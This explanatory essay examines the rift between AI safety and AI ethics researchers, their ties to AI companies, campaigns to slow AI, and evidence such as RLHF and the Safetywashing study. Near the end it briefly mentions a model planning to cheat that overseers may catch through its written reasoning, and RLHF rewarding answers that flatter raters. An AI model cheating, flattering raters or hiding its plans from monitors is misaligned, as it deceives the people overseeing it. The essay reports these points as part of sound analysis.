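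Häggström, who defends the safety side, concedes part of the complaint. He writes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all pay at least lip service to safety, for instance by signing the May statement, and yet race ahead. Safety researchers have made a similar complaint about ethics teams. In a passage from her Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022), excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022), Piper wrote that many alignment researchers regarded ethics work at the top laboratories as "basically just glorified public relations". She added that in surveys most AI ethics experts didn't expect the leading companies to start putting moral and social concerns first.

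Gebru's own case suggests that the alignment researchers had a point, since Google could present its Ethical AI team as proof of its good intentions until the team's research became inconvenient. The complaint about legitimacy therefore applies to any critic a company employs. It applies more strongly to safety researchers only if companies gain more from their presence, which is plausible when their warnings also advertise the product.

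### Who sets the agenda

Gebru's essay asserted that EA was driving AI research, but asserting it doesn't explain how a small movement could do so. Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors took up that question in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an article in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They treat people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk as one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Their method is descriptive. They examine the places where the community recruits people and produces its claims, and ask how its social, intellectual and organisational habits keep it going. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, lists the four they chose:

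- **Online community-building.** Career advisers and web forums bring people in. Ahmed and her co-authors imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to end badly. A number makes a distant possibility something a funder or minister can plan around.
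- **Safety research.** Papers turn the community's moral concern into technical problems, and members share and discuss many of them on the same forums.
- **Prize competitions.** Sponsors offer money for work on questions they have chosen, which can draw in people from outside.

Members then move into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so they keep contributing to the public discussion of AI. The imagined student eventually notices that the community that shaped her career also shapes how journalists and politicians think.

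Much of this would be true of any successful field. Cancer researchers also have career advisers, forecasts, papers and prizes, and nobody takes these as evidence that cancer isn't a serious problem. Ahmed and her colleagues also didn't study AI ethics in similar depth, so they can't tell whether safety researchers pushed other questions aside or only added their own.

The study does give readers a reason to discount agreement within the community. If ten forecasters learned to think about AI on the same forums, their ten similar forecasts are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a friendlier version of this criticism. It argues that safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

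The complaint matters in practice because of its bearing on government policy. Lazar and Nelson warned that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate just after Britain had put £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models and announced a safety summit. Governments were still setting their priorities at the time. A ministry that knows little about AI will ask experts what to worry about. If the experts with the most access to the newest models are safety researchers on good terms with the developers, the ministry will mostly hear about the problems those researchers study.

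### TESCREAL and its critics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a more sweeping explanation of why companies and safety researchers are close. They think the two groups belong to one ideological family, which they named TESCREAL in 2023. DAIR's *TESCREAL* expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, people in this family want to use technology to improve or replace the human body, expect superhuman machines, and hope humanity's descendants will settle space.

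DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres. They trace the moral thinking behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that attitudes such as racism and ableism survive among the people building AGI, and that these people produce systems that harm marginalised groups, then evade accountability by using the language of "safety". Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety procedures, instead of an AGI that supposedly knows everything. A hiring program has a defined task, so an outsider can at least check whether it ranks equally qualified people equally.

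At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym was meant to avoid describing every person's links to every movement, which would have made the paper unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, helped to found longtermism and had close ties to both the rationalists and EA. In a summary of the paper, Globaia adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of the views in it.

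If safety researchers want the same future as the developers, they make poor watchdogs over AI companies. Häggström reports Torres's prediction that even those who now call for a slowdown will join the race to superintelligence once they think alignment is solved. Häggström used to find it absurd to group safety researchers with "accelerationists", who want AI companies to go as fast as they can, but he came to see some signs that the grouping was right. AI Impacts, a group with no wish to discredit safety research, also attributes the friendship between researchers and developers to a shared hope for a technological utopia.

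Brennan accepts in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people given this label have something in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect AI to determine the course of the future, though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. Brennan writes that a medieval peasant would similarly notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But the label doesn't show what a particular person believes. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to colonise space or become posthuman, and Brennan accuses Torres of treating them all as followers of one creed.

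Torres also argues that people who expect trillions of future lives could justify almost any harm to those alive now. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting this way. Large EA funders spread their money between present and future people, and 80,000 Hours advises against taking harmful jobs. But 80,000 Hours does recommend some jobs at companies that may be making the world more dangerous overall, which weakens the second example.

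Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of spending page after page digging up links between their targets and discredited ideas, and of cutting a quotation misleadingly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had said that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias, but had added that bias was happening now and needed urgent action. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the addition. If so, they made Hinton appear to dismiss bias when he had only called it the less serious threat.

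Even if the history is accurate, it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, because a belief with disreputable origins can still be true. It is more convincing as a warning about motives. The most relevant evidence for that warning is the shared hope for AGI, which doesn't depend on a link to eugenics.

### Money and talent

Roytburg and Miller call the complaint about resources the "Distraction Argument". It holds that talent, funding and attention are limited, so whatever goes to preventing an unlikely catastrophe is unavailable for addressing harm that people, many of them from marginalised groups, already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness must wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative future danger. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, quotes the historian David Brock, who calls such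 dangers "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have".

The imagined student shows how this could happen to talent. She was first interested in the ethics of technology and might have become an auditor of hiring software, but the people who offered her advice, companionship and a career cared about something else. As for money, Ahmed and her co-authors describe how Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund put large sums into the field in 2022. FTX collapsed less than a year after the fund began, but by then the fund's grants had widened the community's influence.

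The argument holds only if the pool of money and attention is more or less fixed, which probably depends on whose it is. A donor who loses interest in AI catastrophe may turn to pandemics or malaria nets, in which case AI ethics gains nothing. A government's budget for AI research is closer to a fixed sum. A company's budget for staff who work on risk may be closer still, so crowding out seems most likely inside the companies. Attention can also grow. A newspaper reader alarmed by talk of extinction may become curious about AI's other harms, and Häggström cites two preliminary studies that suggest this happens.

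Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint that, from an engineer's point of view, AI ethics researchers often make recommendations that are hard to put into practice. A call for "justice" doesn't tell a developer what to change in a model. This might explain why a company would rather fund alignment research, but it doesn't excuse the company, since paying data labellers more is a specific recommendation.

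### Silence

A researcher may keep quiet without being ordered to if she knows that her next project needs early access to a model, that her former students work for its developer, or that she may want a job there herself. DAIR's reply described academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing both Ahmed's study and the TESCREAL paper, went further, writing that what people can say in mainstream computer science appears to depend on "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

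Gebru's departure shows the risk of speaking up. Some effective altruists have taken her side. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell unfair and a sign that a few firms hold unaccountable power. Her case is good evidence of how a company may treat criticism, but only indirect evidence that safety researchers withhold theirs, since she was an ethics researcher and did speak up.

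Jack Clark gave the charge more direct support in August 2022. Clark co-founded Anthropic and had been policy director at OpenAI, so he had no obvious reason to help the critics. In a remark that Piper reported, he wrote that some people who work on long-term AI policy "ignore, minimize, or just [do] not consider" the immediate harms of deployed systems. He named nobody and gave no numbers. He also grouped different failings together. The critics' charge fits someone who plays down what she knows about data labellers better than someone who has never thought about them.

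Ignorance may well explain much of the neglect. Piper observed that alignment researchers often didn't know which problems ethics researchers were working on. Separating ignorance from dependence on companies would require comparing safety researchers who have company ties with those who have none. If both groups are equally quiet about military contracts, access doesn't explain their silence.

Safety researchers have also avoided an awkward subject within their own field. Häggström recalls that talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among them until essays such as Alexander's and Katja Grace's in 2022. He says this was because they feared looking like Luddites. If people convinced that AI might kill everyone could avoid discussing a slowdown to protect their reputations, some could plausibly avoid discussing a company's contractors.

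### Neglect of whose duty?

A researcher who works on pandemics isn't guilty of neglecting road accidents. Safety researchers could likewise say that they aren't guilty of neglecting bias, and an objection by one of their critics seems at first to support this defense.

Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, objects to calling the division between AI safety and AI ethics a "schism". She wrote *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* (Bender, 2023) after journalists asked her about it. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, she points out that a schism is a break in something that was once whole, and she denies that the two were ever one. She sees one side as making noise about fantasies of all-powerful machines and the other as documenting what companies do in the name of AI. In her view, calling this a debate between two halves of a field gives the fantasies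 a standing they haven't earned and hides the research on actual harm.

The two fields' separate origins support her on the narrow point. Roytburg and Miller call the split they found among co-authors a "schism," but two groups that had never been united would produce the same pattern.

If AI safety and AI ethics were never one field, then safety researchers didn't abandon a common project. Critics can still give two reasons to hold them responsible for neglecting present harms. First, the word "safety" can be taken to cover those harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count work on bias as AI safety, and a ministry that hires a "safety" expert may reasonably expect her to know about it. Second, the closer safety researchers are to a developer, the harder it is for them to say that its present conduct is somebody else's subject. Similarly, a pandemic researcher who took a job at a car company,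 advised the government on the company's products and never mentioned the brakes would be open to criticism.

Alexander thinks the two groups have a common interest whether or not they share a past. Soon after ChatGPT's release, when users had found ways to make it produce racist slurs and drug recipes, he urged both groups to unite because the leading companies didn't know how to control their AIs. Häggström endorses this at the end of his essay. The argument works well for slurs, which the company also wants to prevent, but less well for underpaid labellers or military sales, where the company is in full control and doing what it intends.

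### Deliberate distraction or cheap neglect

Some critics go further and say that the people who talk about catastrophe mean to distract the public from present harms. Such claims multiplied after the 2023 letters, and Häggström treats them as conspiracy theories.

There is some evidence that companies try to distract governments. In a thread posted the same weekend as his remark about immediate harms, Clark (2022), who knew the field well, wrote that a surprisingly large share of policy work at big technology companies amounts to "follow the birdie", or drawing officials' attention away from some area of technical progress. But he didn't say that companies used catastrophe as the distraction, and they could use almost any topic.

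The strong claim fits the record of safety researchers badly. Shane Legg was writing about superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, when he had no product to divert attention from. The March letter asked companies to stop training their best models, which would have hurt their business. Outsiders cannot rule out that an executive who signed the May statement had mixed motives. But to extend this to hundreds of scientists, a critic would need documents or testimony, and the critics named here rely mostly on who benefits.

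The weaker claim is that good relations make present harms easy to neglect, even without bad intentions. Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer writes that AI might one day escape human control. She risks little, because her chief executive has signed a statement to the same effect. If she writes that her employer's hiring product marks women down, or asks what its contractors pay, the legal department will get involved, because she has named a product, a customer or a supplier. Even if she never consciously chooses the safer subject, praise and promotion can draw her to it, especially when the alternative means meetings about what she wrote.

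Unlike the strong claim, this account implies that the same researcher should also be reluctant to criticise her own company's specific failures to guard against catastrophe, because they are just as embarrassing as bias. If dependence is the cause, safety researchers should write plenty about danger in general but little about their own employers, on any subject. If they instead criticise their employers freely over catastrophe but never over labour or weapons, the better explanation is that they don't much care about labour or weapons.

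### Which complaints survive if the risk is real

Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström describes as an AI ethicist, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, all four complaints are more or less valid. Häggström agrees that there would then be a strong case for moving the money, but he thinks she is wrong.

He had expected each camp to tell the other to step back, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. On the safety side he found little beyond a snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's, and the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethics researchers' work. This is his impression of the literature rather than a count, though it agrees with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that ethics papers were more likely to try to discredit the other field. The difference may partly reflect unequal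 power, since people with money, access and the attention of ministers have little need to ask anyone to step aside.

He also finds that ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk rarely say what is wrong with the argument for it, and that the objections they do offer tend to fail. He infers that they have no strong objections, and looks for psychological reasons for their dismissal. One reason he suggests, which he calls speculative, is that people used to seeing society as a conflict between the privileged and the marginalised find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone.

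The inference is too quick, since a person may leave an argument unanswered because she finds it unworthy of her time, or because she thinks those who predict catastrophe should prove their case first. DAIR's reply does contain the beginnings of an objection, that people see a mind in a language model where there is none, but this doesn't show that a system without a mind couldn't do great damage. Attacks on longtermism don't answer the argument either. Häggström now prefers to make it without distant generations, because the people at risk include everyone alive today.

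The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* argues that ridiculing language models in this way led outsiders to reject the critics' other arguments too, including the sound ones about power in the industry. Those arguments don't depend on the models being weak, since a data labeller's wage, for example, is just as low if the system she trains is highly capable.

If the risk is real and substantial, the complaint about money is weakened most. A society facing a serious chance of extinction should spend heavily to prevent it, and some of that money may have to come from other good causes. AI ethics researchers could still fairly ask why it should come from their field.

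The complaint about the agenda still holds in part. Governments would be right to listen to people who study catastrophe, but not only to them, and the affected groups on DAIR's list would have the same claim to a hearing as before. The complaint about legitimacy may even be stronger, because if these systems could kill everyone, it matters a great deal whether a company has earned the trust that safety researchers help it win.

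The reality of extinction risk barely weakens the charge that safety researchers stay silent about present harms, because one real danger does not justify concealing another. A defender of close ties can reply that access to the newest models is worth some silence, and this may be correct if access lowers the chance of extinction enough. But the reply concedes the critics' claim that close ties involve some neglect of present harms, and the people who suffer those harms had no say in the trade-off.

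## The objection from people who also fear catastrophe

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that AI might destroy humanity. In December 2022, four months after Alexander's essay, she argued that people who believe this had dismissed the most obvious response, which is to try to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. She said people around her had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, and cheerfully admitted that this was ambitious. She said that when it proved too hard and somebody suggested slowing AI down, they replied that coordinating so many people was hopeless.

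This double standard bothers her more than any particular policy. She tentatively guesses that some efforts to slow AI would do good, though she says she could go either way.

Grace suspects that "slowing down" makes her colleagues think of terrorism or an impossible world treaty, but she lists more ordinary options. People could persuade funders and chip makers to stop pushing AI forward, move money from building large models to understanding them, or get companies to agree in advance when they would pause. None of this requires treating a company as an enemy. She also guesses, on what she admits is little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow things down a fair amount. People on good terms with those leaders would be well placed to try.

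She also argues that restraint is common. Biologists organised a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA and then worked under agreed guidelines. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that societies do hold back valuable technologies, sometimes with terrible consequences, but they are weaker evidence about AI because a country that delayed a vaccine didn't have to fear that a rival would use one to take power.

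### Whether it is a race

Grace examines that fear with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other has. She then supposes that if either player builds, there is a 50% risk that both lose all their wealth.

| You | Your rival | Your payoff with no risk of doom | Your payoff with a 50% risk |
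|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Builds | −1 | −6 |
| Build | Holds off | +9 | −1 |
| Hold off | Builds | −10 | −10 |
| Hold off | Holds off | 0 | 0 |

Without the risk, your best choice is to build whether or not your rival does, which is the usual picture of an arms race. With the risk, your best choice is to do what your rival does, so both of you can safely hold off if each trusts the other to do the same. If you keep her payoffs but vary the risk, building is always best below 45% and never best above 90%.

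The game treats extinction as no worse than being robbed. If extinction were ten times worse, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%, and over most of the range the players' problem would be trust. But each player acts on its own estimate of the risk. A chief executive who puts the risk at 1% is still in an arms race, which was Alexander's worry about Facebook.

Grace's second model is more relevant to Alexander's argument. Two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and each one's safety work also helps the other, but half as much. In one version, misaligned AI carries only a 7% risk of doom, plus a further 7% risk of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The careful developer still does best by working only on safety, although it is then certain to lose, because its research gets the winner halfway to full safety. Alexander's careful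 company does good mainly by arriving first, whereas Grace's can do good even when it loses, provided that the winner uses the research it published. Grace has little confidence in either model and says small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice.

### What safety researchers owe the companies

Some safety researchers thought pushing for a slowdown would be "defecting" against friends who build AI. Grace objects to the word because it makes the cautious side look dishonourable. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world either, and in her survey the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the chance that AI would do so at 5–10%. She adds that no one has a moral right to endanger everybody else. She asks why "cooperation" should mean safety researchers keep quiet about what they want while the companies keep building.

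The companies might still retaliate. In that case, she says, safety researchers should say "we might get punished" rather than "we shouldn't defect". This removes the supposed obligation to the companies, but retaliation could still hinder research. A researcher who loses access to a model can no longer work with it, whether or not the company was entitled to take it away.

Grace answers the practical problem by suggesting that somebody else could do the campaigning. When people warn that "we" would damage our relations with the companies, they usually mean the safety community, which is a tiny fraction of the people with a stake in the matter. "We" can also mean the United States. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in a great position to propose that both countries slow down, and people could tell China that.

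She is sceptical about having safety-minded people inside the companies, because if a superhuman system would pursue its own goals whoever switched it on, it hardly matters how that person feels. Even so, she would "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

### The 80,000 Hours job board

A movement can distance itself from a company by no longer sending it recruits. 80,000 Hours runs a job board that many people in effective altruism use, and in February 2024 one of its staff defended listing some non-safety jobs at AI companies as good career steps. That July, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) called on the organisation to remove OpenAI altogether. Raemon also preferred removing Anthropic, but thought the case for that was less clear.

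OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it then had to its superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people. According to Raemon, the company gave the team nothing close to that and disbanded it when its leader, Jan Leike, left. Raemon also pointed to the agreements that had kept former staff from criticising OpenAI, since they made its promises hard to check. Raemon allowed that some people might do good at OpenAI and that the movement should maintain diplomatic relations with it, but argued that doing good there would take unusual skill and knowledge of the company, and that a job board sends people who may have neither.

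The manager of the board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety. But he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer, and the board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Raemon answered that this restriction relied on OpenAI's own job descriptions, and that a company can call ordinary product work "alignment". The manager said he would change his mind about a team if its published research didn't match its description.

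Another critic argued that anyone who learned of OpenAI only from a job board was unlikely to contribute much to safety. The listings would therefore mainly influence people who were hesitating, and the board's reputation might persuade them to apply. 80,000 Hours kept the listings but reworded its disclaimers to look less like an endorsement. The board's choice of AI employers probably matters more now, because in July 2026 its staff stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, as they explain in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026).

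### The Statement on Superintelligence and the two camps

In October 2025 FLI, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a 30-word Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be developed safely and controlled, and the public clearly supports it. The pause letter had asked for six months, but this prohibition could last for decades or permanently. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*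 reported more than 50,000 signatories.

Max Tegmark, FLI's founder and chair, offered the statement to the heads of all the American frontier developers, and none of them signed. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) concludes that the movement contains two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so its own company or country had better build it first, while Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, and Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which a maker must prove safe before selling.

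Tegmark doesn't assume that everyone at an AI company is in Camp A. An employee of a top company told him that he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career. Tegmark invited such people to promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did too.

Commenters on the post objected to the division. One agreed that the distinction mattered but feared that asking people to pick a side would deepen the split. This commenter also noted that Camp B combines people who never want superintelligence with people who want it once it is safe. Others replied that both groups want the same thing for now and can argue about the rest after a moratorium. Another commenter proposed a third camp for people too unsure of either approach to abandon one.

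An OpenAI employee's reasons for not signing were that nobody has agreed on a definition of superintelligence, or on what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general, and that a prohibition might drive the work into secrecy. These reasons have little to do with wanting to race. The employee also doubted that signing would harm anyone's career at OpenAI. A commenter who leaned towards Camp A complained that advocates of a worldwide ban had left out the hard part, which is how countries preparing for war with one another would agree to one and enforce it. Researchers have since drafted such an agreement, but that doesn't show that governments would sign it.

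Tegmark's division fits the statement better than people's actual views. Rohin Shah doubts that a slowdown would help, but he isn't urging anyone to race, and neither is 80,000 Hours. Amodei didn't sign the statement but has since called for a slower pace.

### Protests and the turn to the public

Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI want to halt the AI race. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does too, after decades of treating public persuasion as a distraction from technical work. Its president, Nate Soares, has since toured to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. In February 2026, the two met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

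Even some alignment researchers find MIRI's aim strange. One of them notes in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* that MIRI's leaders put the chance of doom above 90%, far higher than experienced colleagues such as Shah do. The writer came to think that much of this gap comes from different expectations about people rather than machines. MIRI's leaders believe that rivalry and cut corners could ruin alignment even if it is fairly easy. On that view, a safety team inside a company could find the right method and the company could still misapply it. The writer leans towards working hard on alignment while slowing AI progress as far as possible, and worries that experts who call each other foolish in public will give everyone else an excuse to ignore them all.

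In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Speakers included Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. The protesters demanded, among other things, that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did.

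On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence and intimidation, but a public campaign can't fully control who its message reaches.

### Who joined the coalition

Alexander had imagined a coalition that ran from trade unions and fairness campaigners to conservatives. Part of it appeared in March 2026, when FLI helped to organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets out 34 principles, including human control of AI and limits on concentrated power. The organisations behind it include PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's largest union federation. Bannon and several Christian groups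 joined them. Cuthbertson (2026), in *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi*, a Turkish translation of an Independent article, reports that the organisers deliberately left out industry representatives.

AI ethics was represented too, at least by individuals. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists Meredith Whittaker among the endorsers. She had called existential risk a ghost story, but she didn't need to believe in it to support mandatory labels on AI-generated content, or criminal liability for executives whose products do serious harm. Neither Dawn nor Cuthbertson names a civil-rights organisation among the endorsers, and neither mentions Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR. Transformer points out that the people AI already hurts most, such as content moderators in Nairobi and women humiliated by deepfakes, are among the least represented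 in the safety movement.

The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement is a mistake. He told Transformer that the causes that draw crowds, such as stopping data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and that a movement that tried to address everyone's concerns could drop extinction from its agenda. A 2025 survey gives him some support, as existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First disagrees. He expects Congress to pass something on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and he expects organised groups of voters to shape it.

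Extinction has stayed on the agenda so far. In autumn 2026, YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined were collecting signatures for a global slowdown through international agreements. They are the kind of outsiders Grace had in mind. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

### Why restriction might fail

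The protesters in San Francisco had chosen Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caution, and Alexander feared that this kind of pressure would help less careful rivals. But they demanded a promise to pause if everyone else does, which avoids his objection because Anthropic wouldn't have to pause until its rivals agreed to. The binding standards Tegmark favours would also avoid it if they covered every developer, but a resignation or boycott aimed at one company would not.

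Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who studies industrial economics, thinks restriction would fail even if it applied to everyone. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argues that delay helps only if society would handle AI better later than now, and that American institutions have been getting less competent for decades. In his view, someone who expects superintelligence soon should therefore want it sooner, before institutions decline further. He doesn't expect it soon himself, and would rather people spent their careers repairing institutions.

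Landau-Taylor may be right about institutions, but many advocates of delay mainly want time for alignment research, and technical findings accumulate even under bad governments. He mentions that alignment research lags behind, but judges delay almost entirely by its political effects. To defeat the case for delay, he would need to show that further years of research would achieve little, which some pessimists about alignment believe.

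His second argument is harder to dismiss. If campaigners convince the American government that AI will decide humanity's future, he expects it to develop AI for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful technology for a century. The same researchers would carry on in military laboratories. A treaty might prevent this, but campaigners can't control whether their warning persuades a government to sign one or to start a weapons programme.

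Landau-Taylor cites the movement's history as evidence. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The movement's leaders also invited heads of AI companies to recruit at its conferences. In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two leading figures whether their warnings might speed AI up. Both agreed that this was plausible, but neither seemed especially interested.

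He takes this as proof that raising the alarm accelerates AI, and Yudkowsky's warnings did inspire OpenAI's founders, which supports him. But the money and recruits came from people who were trying to stay close to the companies, and Grace and Raemon were asking them to stop.

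## Has closeness made the companies safer?

Landau-Taylor blames closeness for helping to start the AI race. Its defenders say it makes the companies more careful. Nobody can check either claim directly, because we can't observe a world in which safety researchers kept their distance. In that world DeepMind might never have found its first investor, or a company with no safety staff might have built the same models a few years later.

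The next best evidence is what the companies did, but their actions can have several explanations. When a company holds back a model, its safety staff may have persuaded management, but it is also possible that a government demanded the delay, a scandal made the release embarrassing, or the model was a bad product. Insiders deserve the most credit when a company does something that hurts its business but that its own safety researchers wanted, before any scandal and without a law requiring it. Few events meet all these conditions.

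### Research that also improved the products

Safety teams inside the companies have published methods that the whole industry uses. The most influential is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, presented it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with five co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. That makes it one of the results that owe the most to close ties between safety researchers and companies. Some people who fear catastrophe think RLHF did more harm than good.

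RLHF teaches a system things that people recognise when they see them but can't write down as a formula. With a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second system, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

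Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The engineers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

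In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained with RLHF to those from the full-sized original. On this measure, a technique from alignment research made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment.

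Christiano responded to this criticism in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed to get a simple method working before studying harder problems, and that companies could have made chatbots useful by other means, such as training them to imitate good sample answers. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have hidden what the models could already do, so progress might have come later but more abruptly.

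His second point is partly persuasive. Companies with a product to sell would surely have found some way to make it follow instructions. But they might have found it later, and a safety researcher who values each year of delay can't dismiss the loss of even one. RLHF did make chatbots more willing to refuse dangerous requests, but it rewards whatever pleases the raters, who can be wrong or easy to flatter. It probably made existing models safer and also brought more powerful ones closer.

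In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested the related suspicion that companies take credit for safety gains that come simply from making models more capable. They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capabilities score for each model, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between the models. They then checked how closely scores on each safety test correlated with this capabilities score.

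The correlation between models' capability scores and their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, was about 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores ranked the models identically, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was about as high for a test of moral judgement, but much weaker for resistance to prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It was strongly negative for dangerous knowledge, because the more capable models knew more of it.

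A company could therefore build a bigger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. But the correlations don't show that safety research speeds up products, since they would look much the same if nobody had ever worked on truthfulness. RLHF is much better evidence that it does.

The study suggests that the safety work a company has to pay for is work on properties that stay the same or get worse as models improve. One such property is how easily people can monitor a model. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in November that growing capability had made its models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that plans to cheat, which people can catch more easily if it mentions the plan in its written reasoning. Scale alone won't make models easier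 to monitor, so money spent on monitoring is better evidence that a company cares about safety than a high score on TruthfulQA.

### Promises the companies broke or withdrew

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out had ties to effective altruism. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to accept. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

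The board may not have dismissed Altman over safety, though many people saw the crisis as a defeat for the safety side. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Whatever its cause, the crisis matters for the inside strategy because the right to dismiss the chief executive is about the strongest formal power cautious insiders can have, and here it failed in less than a week. Commercial interest explains the failure best, since the employees held stakes in the company and Microsoft could have hired nearly all of them.

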